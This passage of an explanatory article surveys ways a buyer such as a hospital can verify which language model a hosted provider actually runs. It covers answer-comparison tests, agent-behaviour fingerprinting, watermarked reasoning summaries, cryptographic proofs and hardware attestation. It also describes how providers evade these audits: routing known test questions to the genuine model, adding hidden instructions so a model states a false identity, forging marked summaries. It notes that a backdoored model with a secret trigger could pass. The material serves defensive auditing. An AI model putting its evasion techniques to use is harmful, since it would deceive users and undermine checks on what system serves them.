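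If P always answers "no change", any two of its answers match in both words, so K(P, P) = 2. If Q answers "no change" half the time and "no growth" the other half, K(Q, Q) and K(P, Q) are both 1.5. Then D = 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. If Q gave each answer as often as P does, D would be zero.

With a limited number of answers, D varies by chance. The tester can pool the two sets of answers, split them at random and recompute D, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original D is larger than nearly all the recomputed values, the two sources probably differ.

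Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had compressed or changed to leave a hidden statistical mark in their text. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, its median detection rate for these changes was 77.4 per cent. It always detected a swap to an unrelated model, but detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about 75 per cent of the time. It was poor at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, though many users would accept that difference.

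They then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. To avoid penalising ordinary rounding, they flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's services failed, and one differed from Meta's model about as much as a different model would.

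The audit doesn't prove that those companies cheated. A provider might have compressed the model, added a watermark or implemented a setting incorrectly, and the test can't distinguish between these causes. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. But the team says it did not share the results with any provider before publication.

Another limitation is that the hospital cannot always run the reference model itself. It can download and run an open model, but for a closed model it has to trust the developer's official service as the reference. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, run every week, would wrongly flag an honest provider two or three times a year.

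### Providers that try to avoid detection

Cai and colleagues tested whether such methods still work when a provider hides a substitution. Compression alone defeated several of them. They trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed versions, and the classifiers were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier research, similar classifiers had been right about 98 per cent of the time when telling unrelated models apart.

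Asking the model to identify itself was no more reliable. The answers usually gave the model's family or developer correctly, but not its size or whether it had been compressed. A provider can also add a hidden instruction to give a false identity, which worked on most of the models tested.

The equality test detected compression of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. It did better on larger models, but its detection rate fell as the provider sent a smaller share of requests to the substitute. A provider can also look for repeated questions or known test questions, send those to the genuine model and send the rest to the cheaper one. An auditor should therefore send new questions that resemble ordinary traffic, at unpredictable times.

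Some services also return the probability the model assigned to each token, which reveals much more than the text alone. In March 2025, seven of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned at least some of these probabilities. But a provider can stop returning them, or obtain them from the genuine model whenever it suspects an audit.

### Why including a substituted answer is not detecting it

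Suppose a provider sends 5 per cent of requests, chosen at random, to another model. The chance that 50 random requests include at least one substituted answer is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

On average, 2.5 of the 50 answers come from the other model. But the hospital doesn't know which ones, and each may look normal.

In the number example, the genuine model picks 7 in 60 per cent of attempts and the substitute in 30 per cent. If the substitute answers 5 per cent of requests, the share of 7s falls only to 58.5 per cent. Among 50 answers, the hospital would expect 29.25 7s instead of 30, while chance typically moves the count by three or four. Even if the hospital knew exactly how often the genuine model picks 7, it would need about 8,400 requests to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the substitution at a 5 per cent false alarm rate. It would need only about 20 if the substitute answered every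 request.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test a remote model by repeatedly asking it five questions, each with a short list of possible answers such as letters, numbers or colours. They compare the answers to each question with stored ones from the official service, then combine the five results, giving most weight to the strongest evidence. An audit takes 250 requests, which together cost between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models for which they calculated costs. They report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, but in these pairings the substitute answered every request.

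The method can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute. If the genuine model picks 7 in 60 per cent of attempts, the substitute in 30 per cent and the service in 45 per cent, the substituted share is

(0.60 − 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.5.

These estimates assume that the auditor has reference answers from the substitute and that the relay sends the substitute the same share of every kind of request. Miao and colleagues tested them only in simulations built from stored answers. They also found that changing a service's settings could make the test fail even when the model was the same, so a failure may mean only that the relay added a hidden instruction.

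### Identifying the model behind a coding agent

This comparison is harder with a coding agent because the agent's text depends partly on the harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the agent's actions as evidence instead. In their method, LIDAR, the auditor runs the harness on their own computer, so a remote provider cannot alter the record of which files the agent opened or which tests it ran.

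The auditor gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In the first, the agent fixes a function that mishandles blank text, and only one version tells it to run a test before finishing. In the second, the auditor checks how the agent responds when a test fails because of a temporary error. In the third, one version includes an outdated test that contradicts the instructions. Models handle these tasks differently. On the first, for example, one model edited the file and replied immediately, another reread its edit before replying, and a third ran the tests.

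LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent ran a test after its last edit, and compares them with earlier runs of known models. Wang and colleagues tested it on 24 models in three harnesses. They first asked it to identify each model from the full list of 24, then tested whether it could recognise models missing from its references:

| Harness | Correctly identified from 24 | Known models correctly accepted | Unknown models wrongly accepted |
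|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

The second and third columns of figures are more relevant to an audit, because a dishonest provider may use a model that the auditor has never seen. In a single audit, a quarter or more of genuine models would not get the right verdict. A stricter setting reduced wrong acceptances to 2.5 per cent, but LIDAR then correctly accepted only 58.8 per cent of the known models. The final test included only four unknown models, so the rates could be quite different for others.

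Telling six of the models to hide their identity reduced LIDAR's accuracy from 97.2 to 91.7 per cent in one harness and did not reduce it in another. The researchers did not test a model trained to imitate another, a provider that switches models during a task, or one that recognises the published test tasks. They describe LIDAR's verdicts as behavioural evidence, not proof of which weights are running.

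### Marking a model's reasoning summaries

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning alongside its answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMMARK, a method that hides a mark in these summaries. SUMMARK requires the provider to work with a trusted auditor before the service starts.

For each approved model, the auditor secretly chooses about 30 per cent of the vocabulary. It then trains an adapter that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. The provider turns the adapter on only for summaries, so the mark doesn't affect the answers. Later, the auditor counts the secret tokens in a summary and calculates

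Z = (C − μ) / σ,

where C is the count, μ is the average for genuine summaries of that length and σ is their typical variation. If genuine summaries contain 100 secret tokens on average, with a σ of 8, a summary with only 62 has a Z of −4.75 and probably came from another model.

Zhang and colleagues tested SUMMARK on four small models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it detected 99.9 per cent of substitutions on mathematics questions, 97.5 per cent on general questions and 100 per cent on programming questions. Half of the test summaries came from substitutes, compared with 5 per cent in the earlier example. But SUMMARK judges each summary separately, so a low share of substitutes weakens it less than it weakens a comparison of averages. At the rates for general questions, 10,000 summaries with 5 per cent substituted would produce about 488 correct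 alarms and 95 false ones.

SUMMARK was less reliable when a provider changed the wording of summaries. Translating them into another language and back reduced average detection on the mathematics questions to 79 per cent, and to 57.4 per cent for the worst pair of models. A provider could also train a substitute to imitate marked summaries, and in the worst case SUMMARK accepted 62.9 per cent of these forgeries. It often missed compression of the smallest model to 8-bit weights, detecting only 3.6 per cent of cases on programming questions.

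Even a perfect result would apply only to the summary. A provider could use the approved model to write a marked summary and a cheaper model to write the answer.

### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that an answer came from particular weights, without relying on the model's style. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value such as the root of a Merkle tree of the weights, which ties the developer to those weights without listing them. For each request, the provider returns the answer and a proof that those weights produced it. The hospital checks the proof against the commitment, which takes far less computation than running the model.

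In the toy model that multiplies a shadow's width by 2, the commitment fixes the weight at 2. For a 6 mm shadow, a full proof would show that 2 × 6 = 12 and that 12 is above the alarm threshold. A proof for a real model has to cover billions of such steps. A zero-knowledge proof covers them without revealing the weights, so a provider can keep its model secret.

Full proofs are slow to produce. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) timed zkLLM, a leading system for producing such proofs, on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. The system took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check one.

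Their own scheme checks only a small random part of the calculation. The provider records every intermediate number, commits to the whole record with a Merkle tree and sends the commitment with the answer. After receiving both, the hospital picks one of the output numbers at random. The provider reveals that number, the numbers that fed into it and the weights that connect them, and the hospital repeats the arithmetic. The hospital then picks one of those input numbers at random and checks it the same way, working back to the original question. If a provider ran the toy model with a weight of 1, its record would show 6 where the committed weight gives 12, and the check would fail.

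| | zkLLM | Random-path scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's work | 388.3 seconds to produce a proof | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the record, plus a little time to reveal the selected parts |
| Hospital's checking time | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |
| Proof size | 183 kilobytes | About 3.4 megabytes |
| What a valid proof establishes | The answer follows from the committed weights | The provider probably did not run a substantially different model |

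The random-path scheme gives a weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. It assumes that a cheating provider runs another model and submits that model's real record. The researchers found clear differences between the records of Llama 2's chat and base versions. They also tried to forge records that would pass and failed on all of the roughly 3.5 million paths, but this shows only that the attacks they tried did not work.

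A provider that can invent any record could change a single number in a layer of 4,096. One random path would detect the change with a probability of at most 1/4,096, so the hospital would need about 12,300 paths for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. Anchuri and colleagues leave open how to protect against every kind of cheating by a language model provider. They argue that a modest chance of detection may still deter a company that handles many requests and faces a heavy penalty if caught. The scheme also reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate numbers, so a provider with a secret model may refuse to use it.

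Like a signature, neither kind of proof reveals a backdoor that was in the weights before the developer committed to them.

### What each method asks of the provider

| Method | What the provider has to do | What the hospital has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers or agent behaviour | Answer requests as usual | The reference model, and that the provider does not treat test requests differently |
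| Marked reasoning summaries | Use the auditor's adapter for every summary | The auditor, and that the same model wrote the summary and the answer |
| Random-path proof | Record each calculation and reveal parts of it | The published commitment, and that a cheating provider would not forge a convincing record |
| Full cryptographic proof | Produce a proof for every answer | The published commitment and the proof system |
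| Hardware attestation | Run the model on suitable chips and supply signed reports | The chip maker, the reviewed program that loads the model, and everyone with physical access to the server |

Only the statistical methods work without the provider's help, so they are the hospital's main option when it buys through an uncooperative relay. They can expose a crude substitution with little effort, but a service that passes may still be running a substituted or altered model. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that the equality test covers only the answers in the sample. An altered model whose backdoor needs a secret trigger could pass indefinitely.

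If the provider will cooperate, hardware attestation is currently the most practical way to check a large model on every request, because it adds far less delay than a full proof. Cai and colleagues also consider it promising, but say it depends on providers adopting it. A hospital could require attestation in its contract and still send occasional test questions, because forged attestation reports would not make a cheaper model answer like the real one.
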